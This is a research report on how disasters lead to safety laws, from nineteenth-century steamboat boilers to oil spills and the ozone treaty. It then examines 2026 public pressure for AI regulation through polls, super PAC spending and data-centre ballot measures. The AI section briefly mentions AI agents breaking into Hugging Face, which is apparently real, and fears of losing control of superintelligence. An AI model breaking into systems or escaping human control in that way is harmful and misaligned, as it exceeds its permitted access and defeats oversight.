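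### Steamboat boilers and the Franklin Institute

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in Ohio in 1816. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended two safety valves for every boiler, one of them locked so the crew couldn't tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the idea. Alabama required inspections from 1826 and other states followed, but their laws covered only travel within each state.

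In 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure boilers, but it knew very little about them and ran out of time. In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up while leaving Memphis, and about 60 people died. Congress asked the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find out how to prevent such accidents. He hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them.

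The Franklin Institute, a private society for mechanics and inventors in Philadelphia, was already working on the problem. In 1827 it had offered a medal for a safer boiler, but nobody won it. In 1830 it set up a committee of 17, which could afford to send out questionnaires but not to run experiments. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper that August and offered it money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist on the committee, drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500, and Ingham approved it. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

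In this early partnership the government paid, a private body chose the experiments, and that body published the results in its own journal. The steamboat industry contributed nothing, but the researchers could manage without it because they could build boilers themselves. They made a glass one 14 inches long, so that they could watch the water, and an iron one three feet long. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. The experiments disproved three popular theories:

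- Some people thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The researchers found that the water did not split.
- Others thought that water added to an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. Adding water actually lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further.
- Western boatmen believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. The researchers raised the pressure slowly, and the boiler still exploded.

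The committee also tested a safety device that French law required, a plug of soft alloy meant to melt when the boiler got too hot. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the plug and make it unreliable, so Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube. Fressoz explains in *Political economy of safety standards* that France began writing safety standards for high-pressure steam engines in the 1820s, soon after the engines arrived from Britain. Britain left safety to the owners. The French rules are an early exception to the idea that governments wait for accidents at home before they regulate, but at least one of the rules required a device with a flaw that nobody had fixed.

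The experiments took almost seven years. The Franklin Institute published its 84-page first report in 1836 and a report on boiler materials in 1837. It recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Congress showed little interest. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists three obstacles to steamboat laws: the owners' opposition, disagreement about the causes of explosions, and doubts about whether Congress could interfere with private property. Research could help only with the disagreement about causes.

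### A weak law and a strong one

President Martin Van Buren got a steamboat bill through the Senate in January 1838, but the House would not pass it. On 25 April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, while *Invention & Technology*'s figures imply more than 180. The House then passed the bill, which became law in July, about ten weeks after the explosion.

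The 1838 Act required two boiler inspections a year but did not specify what inspectors should check. An inspector's only pay for the job was $5 a visit from the boat's owner, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could not find most weak boilers by looking at them. He needed to do a hydrostatic test, which means filling the boiler with water and raising the pressure above its working level, but the Act did not require one.

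Congress tried again in 1852. Senators had been asking steamboat engineers for advice since 1850, so they had a plan by the time the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River in July 1852, killing at least 70 people. The new Act became law 33 days later. An encyclopedia article, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, says that seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That seems too high, because figures from Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most explosions happened.

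The 1852 Act set up a federal inspection service, so owners no longer paid the inspectors directly. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Every boiler needed a locked safety valve, which the Philadelphia panel had suggested 35 years earlier. The U.S. Congress also gave the rules some force by refusing papers to any passenger steamer that did not comply. Western owners had wanted the government to pay for inspections. They also got Congress to drop an 1838 rule that treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence.

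Multiplying the yearly accident rates in Langlois and colleagues' study by the distances travelled gives these totals for the western rivers:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the first Act took effect | 63 | 735 | 24.6 |
| 1839–52, under the first Act | 151 | 1,557 | 9.2 |
| 1853–60, under the second Act | 47 | 578 | 2.8 |

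Deaths per person-mile (one passenger or crew member travelling one mile) fell by 62% under the weak law and by 70% under the strong one. These declines alone don't show that both laws worked. Travel had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s, and the *Moselle* made 1838 an unusually bad year, so the following years would probably have looked better anyway.

Langlois and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the laws from this trend with the equation

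*log(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b × year + c × log(average boat age) + d × log(average load) + k × law*

where *law* is 0 up to 1852 and 1 afterwards. They estimated *k* at −1.05, which means that the 1852 Act cut the explosion rate by about 65% (since e^−1.05 is about 0.35). A similar term for the 1838 Act never had a significant effect. As a check, they tried other dates for the second law. Pretending that it began in 1848 or 1850 gave no significant effect, and later dates gave weaker effects than the real one.

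They also projected from the earlier pattern that the western rivers would have about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but there were 47. The gap between projected and actual explosions narrowed from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860. If the projection is right, the law brought some improvements a few years sooner than better boilers would have. It probably saved hundreds of travellers' lives in the meantime.

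Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than the laws did. That is possible, but their equation includes no measure of research. The Franklin Institute's report had a print run of only 500 copies, apart from its publication in the journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in his own report, which had a print run of 10,000 copies, and this might have improved safety just before the second Act in 1852. Working engineers also made improvements, such as a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat stood at the dock. The evidence that the 1852 Act worked is better than the evidence for any single cause of the earlier improvement.

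People at the time disagreed about the law. Soon after it took effect in January 1853, Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* reported that a great number of accidents had still happened. A later contributor to the magazine wrote that there had been comparatively few explosions since. Both could be right, because accidents also included fires and sinkings. The western rivers had only five explosions in 1853, which killed ten people.

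The law did not prevent the worst explosion. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a poorly repaired boiler and was badly overloaded with Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons, blew up near Memphis, killing well over 1,000 people. Yet Congress did not overhaul the inspection system until 1871. The disaster drew less attention than it otherwise would have because the Civil War was ending and President Lincoln had been murdered less than two weeks before.

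### Two drug disasters

Elixir Sulfanilamide, the medicine that killed 105 people in 1937, contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Its maker had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal grounds to seize the medicine only because the company had mislabeled it an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, instead of calling it a "solution".

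Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths. Carpenter and Sin argue that the tragedy alone doesn't explain the Act, because reformers used the deaths to win support for a bill that was already pending. Congress had also removed an obstacle to the bill in March 1938, when it settled a long dispute over drug advertising by giving the Federal Trade Commission most of the responsibility for regulating it.

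The tragedy sped up an existing bill and also changed what it required. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement, missing from earlier versions, that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. This became the most important part of the law. A company had to send its safety evidence to the FDA, which normally had 60 days to object. If the FDA did nothing, the company could start selling the drug.

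In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept telling the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it was causing severe birth defects. It affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had about 17 known cases, most of them from pills the company had given to doctors for trials. The law that followed the elixir deaths had helped to prevent a much larger disaster in the United States 24 years later.

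Even so, thalidomide led to another American law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices and exaggerated claims, but his bill was in trouble by June 1962. In July the *Washington Post* reported that American families had narrowly escaped harm because Kelsey refused to approve the drug. Less than three months later, Congress passed a strengthened bill, though without the price controls and patent changes Kefauver had wanted.

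The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked, and the FDA now had to approve it before it could go on sale. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it harmed unborn children, and existing law already required evidence of safety. The effectiveness rule therefore had little to do with thalidomide, and Kefauver and his allies had wanted it for other reasons.

The rule still did some good. A later review of about 3,400 products already on the market found roughly 1,000 of them ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs each year. His critics replied that new drugs were already becoming harder to find. A law that goes beyond the accident behind it can be useful, but the accident is then weak evidence that the law is needed.

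### Collisions in the air

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Nobody on the ground was responsible for keeping aircraft apart in that airspace, so the crews had to watch for other planes themselves. Congress soon provided more money for radar and air traffic controllers, but the Federal Aviation Act did not become law until August 1958, almost 26 months after the collision.

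President Eisenhower had ordered a study of the airways before the accident, because jets were coming and traffic was growing. In 1957 the study's leader, Edward Curtis, recommended an independent agency to manage civil and military flights together. Congress first set up a temporary board to modernise the equipment. In April and May 1958, military jets hit two more airliners and another 61 people died. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create the agency the day after the May collision, and Eisenhower signed it three months later.

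The Grand Canyon accident led to money and a temporary board. The 1958 Act, which created a permanent agency with power over all the airspace, came only after two more accidents. These were collisions with military aircraft, and the solution fit them better than it fit the first accident, since a shared system for civil and military aircraft might have prevented them. Mid-air collisions still happened under the new agency. In December 1960 two airliners collided over New York, killing 134 people in the air and on the ground.

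### Two oil spills

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled at least 10 million gallons of oil. Nobody died in the accident itself, but the oil killed huge numbers of birds and other animals. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, ending the long deadlock. AI Impacts notes that the Act phased in double hulls for tankers and banned some tankers from Prince William Sound, where the spill happened. The ban was plainly aimed at the *Exxon Valdez*, since it covered any ship that had spilled more than a million gallons since 22 March 1989. The Act also raised liability limits and required spill response plans. Large tanker spills became much rarer in American waters, but they also declined in the rest of the world, where other double-hull rules followed.

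In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. A court later found that about 134 million gallons had reached the sea, more than ten times the amount in the Alaskan spill. The accident was also deadlier, and people could watch the oil pour out on live video. Yet Congress did not act more strongly than it had in 1990, which suggests that harm and visibility are not enough on their own.

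Most of the changes after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill came from government departments. The Obama administration stopped deepwater drilling for several months and wrote new rules on wells and safety management. It also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had been collecting money from oil companies while policing their safety. The House passed a drilling bill by 209 votes to 193 in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012, Congress passed a law that sent most of the water pollution fines to the Gulf Coast, which helped with recovery but did not make drilling safer.

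Congress had a bill ready when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, but not when Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010. It had argued about oil spills for so long before 1989 that everyone knew the options, whereas in 2010 legislators had to work out new drilling rules in a few months. This difference may help explain the two outcomes. But the House did produce a bill after Deepwater Horizon, so a lack of text cannot explain why the Senate failed to vote on it.

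Politics probably explains more. The 1990 bill had support from both parties. By 2010 the parties were much further apart, the Senate usually needed 60 votes out of 100 to pass a contested bill, and Republicans won the House that November. Unemployment was also close to 10%, and many people on the Gulf Coast who were angry about the spill worked in the oil industry or knew somebody who did, so they had reason to oppose a long halt to drilling. But Alaska also depended heavily on oil in 1989, so local jobs alone do not explain the difference between the two cases.

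BP, which operated the well, also made a change in liability law less urgent. The 1990 Act limited what an offshore operator owed for economic damage to $75 million in most cases, on top of clean-up costs. BP said it would not rely on the limit and promised a $20 billion fund for claims. The limit was still too low for the next accident, but Congress no longer had to raise it to help that summer's victims.

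Finally, the Interior Department already had legal power over offshore drilling, so it could tighten the rules without Congress. On this view, Deepwater Horizon led to quite a lot of regulation, though little legislation. However, rules that an administration writes by itself are easier than laws for the next one to change. The government introduced stricter well-control rules in 2016 and relaxed parts of them in 2019. With only two spills and this many differences between them, we can't say how much each difference mattered, but the size of the spill clearly did not decide the outcome.

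### Rules for recombinant DNA before any known harm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about moving genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better.

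About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of this research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4, and required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. They prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose their NIH money.

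Many people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were not satisfied. Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory there, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings in June and July 1976. The city asked for a halt to the riskier work and appointed a board of local residents to study it. After hearing months of evidence, the board said the research could go ahead with extra safeguards. The city made the board's recommendations law in February 1977.

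No known illness or accident had caused any of this, so the case is strong evidence against the claim that people will accept rules only after someone is hurt. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The scientists raised the alarm themselves, most of them depended on one funder, and nobody was yet making much money from the technique. The NIH already knew which laboratories it funded, so it did not have to find and inspect every laboratory in the country.

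The rules did not bind companies that used their own money, although many followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. Critics of Asilomar complained that the scientists had concentrated on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, as further research found less danger than people had feared. Since the relaxation didn't lead to any known disaster, the original risk was probably small. Asilomar therefore shows that rules can be made before harm occurs, but not whether early rules would prevent a harm that would otherwise have happened.

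### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly destroy it. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone from CFCs. In March 1985 a group of countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not require them to cut CFCs.

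Two months after the Vienna Convention was adopted, British scientists announced that they had found a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, now known as the ozone hole. The discovery came too late to have led to the convention, although AI Impacts lists both the convention and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as its results. The protocol also had other causes. The United Nations Environment Programme had been organising talks for years. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had opposed controls but began supporting international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell substitutes.

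Whether the ozone hole was an accident depends on the definition. It meets some of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, since it was rare, it revealed the possibility of serious harm, and the public learned of it at about the same time as most governments. But the ozone loss had been growing for years, so only its discovery was sudden, and almost nobody lives under the hole. AI Impacts rates the harm as significant, citing an estimate that a 10% loss of ozone would lead to 300,000 more cases of the milder skin cancers and 4,500 more melanomas. These cases were projected, unlike the deaths on the *Moselle*.

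The Montreal Protocol came after evidence of danger but before most of the harm, so calling the ozone hole an accident would stretch the word to cover any alarming measurement. The evidence was still incomplete when countries signed the treaty on 16 September 1987. The flights that firmly tied the hole to CFCs took place that August and September, and scientists had not yet published the full results.

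The first version of the Protocol only required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made free-riding less attractive, and it let members tighten the rules as the science improved. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out completely. The ozone hole probably helped create the urgency in 1987, and it had a clearer effect on the 1990 decision because by then scientists were confident about its cause. Countries have since eliminated about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Protocol controls.

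The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986 led to international rules faster than the ozone hole did. About 30 people died within three months, and fallout spread across Europe. That September, governments adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the staff and procedures to draft them, and guidelines to work from. But the treaties mostly deal with what happens after an accident, and governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. The Fukushima accident of 2011 got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding international action plan, although Germany decided to close its reactors.

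### The cases compared

More deaths did not reliably bring a faster law. The *Sultana* killed far more people than the *Moselle*, but Congress took six years to respond to the *Sultana* and ten weeks to respond to the *Moselle*. Nearly all the quickest responses drew on a bill or detailed guidelines that already existed. Having a draft did not guarantee a good law, though. The 1838 steamboat Act had already been through the Senate as a bill, and it still had no measurable effect. Times in the table run from the event to the law or treaty unless the entry gives another starting point.

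| Case | Harm | Time to law or treaty | Draft or plan beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French steam engine standards, 1820s | No mass accident in France first | Not applicable | Academy of Sciences wrote the standards | Safety devices, at least one with a flaw |
| *Aetna*, 1824 | 13 deaths | No law | None | A bill that died in the House |
| *Helen McGregor*, 1830 | About 60 deaths | No law until after the *Moselle* | None | Federal money for research; a failed bill in 1832 |
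| *Moselle*, 1838 | At least 151 deaths | 10 weeks | A bill that had passed the Senate | Weak inspections with no measurable effect |
| Steamboat disasters of 1852 | 238 deaths from explosions on western rivers that year; at least 70 on the *Henry Clay* | 33 days after the *Henry Clay* | Yes, in preparation since 1850 | Explosions about 65% below the trend |
| *Sultana*, 1865 | Well over 1,000 deaths | 6 years | The 1852 Act was already in force | A centralised inspection service |
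| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | 8 months | Yes, but without the main safety rule | Evidence of safety before sale, which helped to keep thalidomide out |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 128 deaths | 26 months, after two more collisions | A study of the airways was under way | One agency for civil and military airspace |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | More than 10,000 babies worldwide; about 17 in the US | 11 months after the German withdrawal | Yes, mainly about prices and false claims | Proof that drugs work; possibly fewer new drugs |
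| Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | None known | City law in 1977; no federal law | Scientists' recommendations | Containment rules, later relaxed |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Mostly future cancers | 28 months | Talks already under way | Cuts in CFCs, then a phase-out |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 deaths within three months; many more expected later | 5 months | Existing international guidelines | Duties to warn other countries, and a framework for aid |
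| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | At least 10 million gallons of oil | 17 months | Yes, after 14 years of argument | Double hulls, higher liability and plans for spills |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths; about 134 million gallons of oil | No major drilling safety law | No bill close to passing | New agencies and drilling rules, some later relaxed |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Reactor meltdowns and mass evacuation | No new treaty at once | Existing treaties | A non-binding international plan; reactor closures in some countries |

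## Public pressure on AI companies and governments

The Deepwater Horizon spill was a huge and visible disaster, but the Senate never voted on a drilling bill in response. How lawmakers respond to AI accidents will also depend on how hard the public pushes them. By the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted stricter rules for AI, but they acted on this mostly by voting against data centres.

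### How much Americans care

In a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

How AI ranks against other concerns also matters, because a legislator can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect anyone's vote. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care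 (41%).

People's views of AI itself changed much less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the Hugging Face break-in. AI seems to have become more important to people who already disliked it. Most of the increase in Navigator's figures came after August, although OpenAI had disclosed the break-in in July. In those weeks a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, several company leaders called for a slowdown and the election campaign reached its peak, so it's hard to say what caused the increase.

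In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. This figure is not directly comparable with Navigator's 21%, because voters could call any number of issues major, whereas Navigator's respondents could pick only five. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% chose "crucial" and 33% "major", but describes the question as being about data centres alone. In a poll of Wisconsin voters, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

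People in some other countries worry less about AI than Americans do. In spring 2025, well before the accidents of 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries. Half of Americans and half of Italians said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

### How the wording changes the answer

Pollsters got very different answers on the same subject depending on what they asked. The table compares Navigator's and Quinnipiac's results with figures from three other sources. The first is an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The second is a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of voters in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The third is Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the website of a campaign for a slowdown.

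| Subject | Wording with a higher figure | Wording with a lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll: 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it | The Pulse of NH: 33% see a high risk of human extinction |
| Stopping development | Team Human: 68% back a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Quinnipiac University Poll: 30% want to stop until someone can evaluate safety; 47% prefer to slow down |
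| A government regulator | MediaPost: 74% want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI | Navigator Research: 33% name a new federal agency among the three bodies they trust most to do it |

People can be very concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely, which probably explains most of the difference in poll results on human survival. Nearly half of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned were only "somewhat" concerned. Most people chose a slowdown in development when polls offered that option, so a campaign that cites support for a pause may be counting many people who would accept a slowdown instead.

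Some poll questions ask people to choose between government regulation and company self-regulation, without offering a combination of the two. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia from 7 to 15 October. Nearly seven in ten, including 61% of Republicans, thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. But Julie Durham, a Republican who uses ChatGPT every day, told the newspaper, "I think it's got to be dual." In Navigator's poll, which offered more choices, the most popular regulators were independent experts from outside both the government and the industry, with 48%, compared with 21% for AI companies.

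Quinnipiac also found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That is strong support, but people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see a slowdown as a drawback. Quinnipiac didn't mention higher prices, lost jobs or China in the question.

### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, signed the statement, but no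 ban followed.

According to Team Human, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, to ask the government to make a slowdown possible because no company can stop alone. Employees' signatures put more pressure on a company than outsiders' do, since the company needs its researchers and they know what it is building. But the request was for government action, so the companies did not have to act first.

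By mid-September the heads of the leading companies publicly supported a slowdown. The letter may have helped, but the Hugging Face break-in happened the same month, and the executives were responding directly to an essay by Amodei. President Trump, whose government would have to act, rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared.

### Employees, customers and campaigners

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%.

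Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Coxon's resignation brought AI safety to a mainstream audience. Amodei published his essay four days later and promised to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic probably needed longer than four days to prepare that promise, so the resignation more likely affected how people received the essay than what Amodei promised.

Employees have a better claim to have changed a decision at OpenAI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, and planned to give another $25 million. The group then helped to defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a primary for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman cancelled the second gift amid "massive pushback" from employees. The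 group still had $34 million in cash in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), so it could manage without the money.

Protests outside company offices have achieved less. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for about a month, demanding that the company stop trying to build ever more powerful AI, but it continued to do so.

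Customers have applied little pressure, although 57% of Americans in the ABC poll called AI bad for society. Half of them also said it was good for them personally. People who stop using ChatGPT may lose a tool they depend on, whereas European shoppers could refuse genetically modified soya without giving up anything they liked. Still, 62% of frequent AI users in Navigator's poll supported more regulation.

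Team Human, launched in autumn 2026, tries to turn this general worry into a political demand. Visitors to its website sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign wants governments to track advanced AI chips and to set up an international watchdog modelled on the one for nuclear energy. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The website also asks for postcodes so it can send each signature to the signer's representative.

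The video creators leading the campaign have more than 300 million subscribers in total, 83 million of them Mark Rober's. That total indicates how many people they might reach, but subscribers have not signed anything, and people who follow several of the channels are counted more than once. The creators signed for different reasons. Joseph's Machines cited the Hugging Face break-in, Lindsay Nikole cited the environment, and Jenny Hoyos cited misinformation. These varied concerns can attract more supporters, but a government could satisfy some of them with rules on fake videos or water use that do nothing about loss of control. There is no sign yet that the campaign has changed a vote or a company's plans.

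### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had a more direct effect on data centres. The Free Press Journal cites a count of 41 local ballot measures to restrict them, across ten states, in November 2026. Voters sided with the industry on only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Some of the measures banned construction, while others only advised officials to act.

Republican politicians had started to change their positions before the election. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the campaign group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some, and Texas then shut down its automatic permit system. Public pressure seems to have changed Abbott's stated policy and, after Public Citizen's finding, how the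 state handled permits.

Abbott still lost to a Democrat who had promised a moratorium on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters overall, so data centres alone can't explain these results.

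Restrictions on building data centres affect AI safety only indirectly. About a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030 is in Texas, so a long halt there could slow AI developers. But they might build in another state instead, and local building rules don't require them to test their models.

### AI money in the midterms

A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI rules. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal rules that would override state laws. Besides Brockman, its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First supports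 stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

Much of this was therefore a contest between groups of technology investors and executives rather than pressure from the public. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won (59%), while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 won (85%), with two races undecided. Leading the Future's rate was higher mostly because it chose safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, including Senator Darline Graham in heavily Republican South Carolina.

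The Bores primary is a poor example of the industry's power, though it is the best known, because Bores lost despite having more money spent for him than against him. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores said the money had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

Campaign spending didn't reliably win politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he ended up supporting state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First helped Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws and will enter the House in January. They already wanted regulation, so the group's money may have affected who sits in Congress without changing any member's mind.

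Public anger may have made the super PACs more cautious. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. He and the observers he interviewed think the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future instead says that money goes further in primaries because candidates are less well known, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The spending figures fit both explanations.

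### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until the country had comprehensive federal rules, according to Common Dreams.

The pause would have much more immediate effect than the ban. The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far below that standard, and a developer might not know whether a new model met it until after training. A ban on superintelligence alone would therefore leave many dangerous systems legal.

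In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause and a ban. But Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, points out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need some Republican support even after their gains in November. The bill could still make milder proposals look moderate. Kahn's study of votes after technological disasters gives some reason for doubt, since bolder bills attracted no more support than usual.

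### The case against regulation

Opponents of strict rules most often mention China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in September when a reporter asked him about slowing down, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece that strongly disagrees with him. If the United States slowed down alone, China could catch up, and Americans might have less influence over how the technology develops. Chinese cooperation is also hard to get. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

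This is a good argument against a long American pause, but a much weaker one against independent tests that take a few weeks. It also has limited public appeal. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it is very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China, although Republicans give that competition more weight than Democrats do.

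Leading the Future also argues for one national framework instead of different rules in every state. Companies have a real complaint, since New York and California already set different deadlines for reporting incidents. But a federal law could set one deadline without being lenient, and states would lose their protections if Congress overrode their laws with a weaker one.

Opponents also fear that stopping data centre construction would hurt the economy. Investors regard it as a major source of American growth, and building workers would lose their jobs. Critics reply that finished data centres employ few people. Most of the public worries more about losing jobs to AI. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 13% saw a big chance that it would create many.

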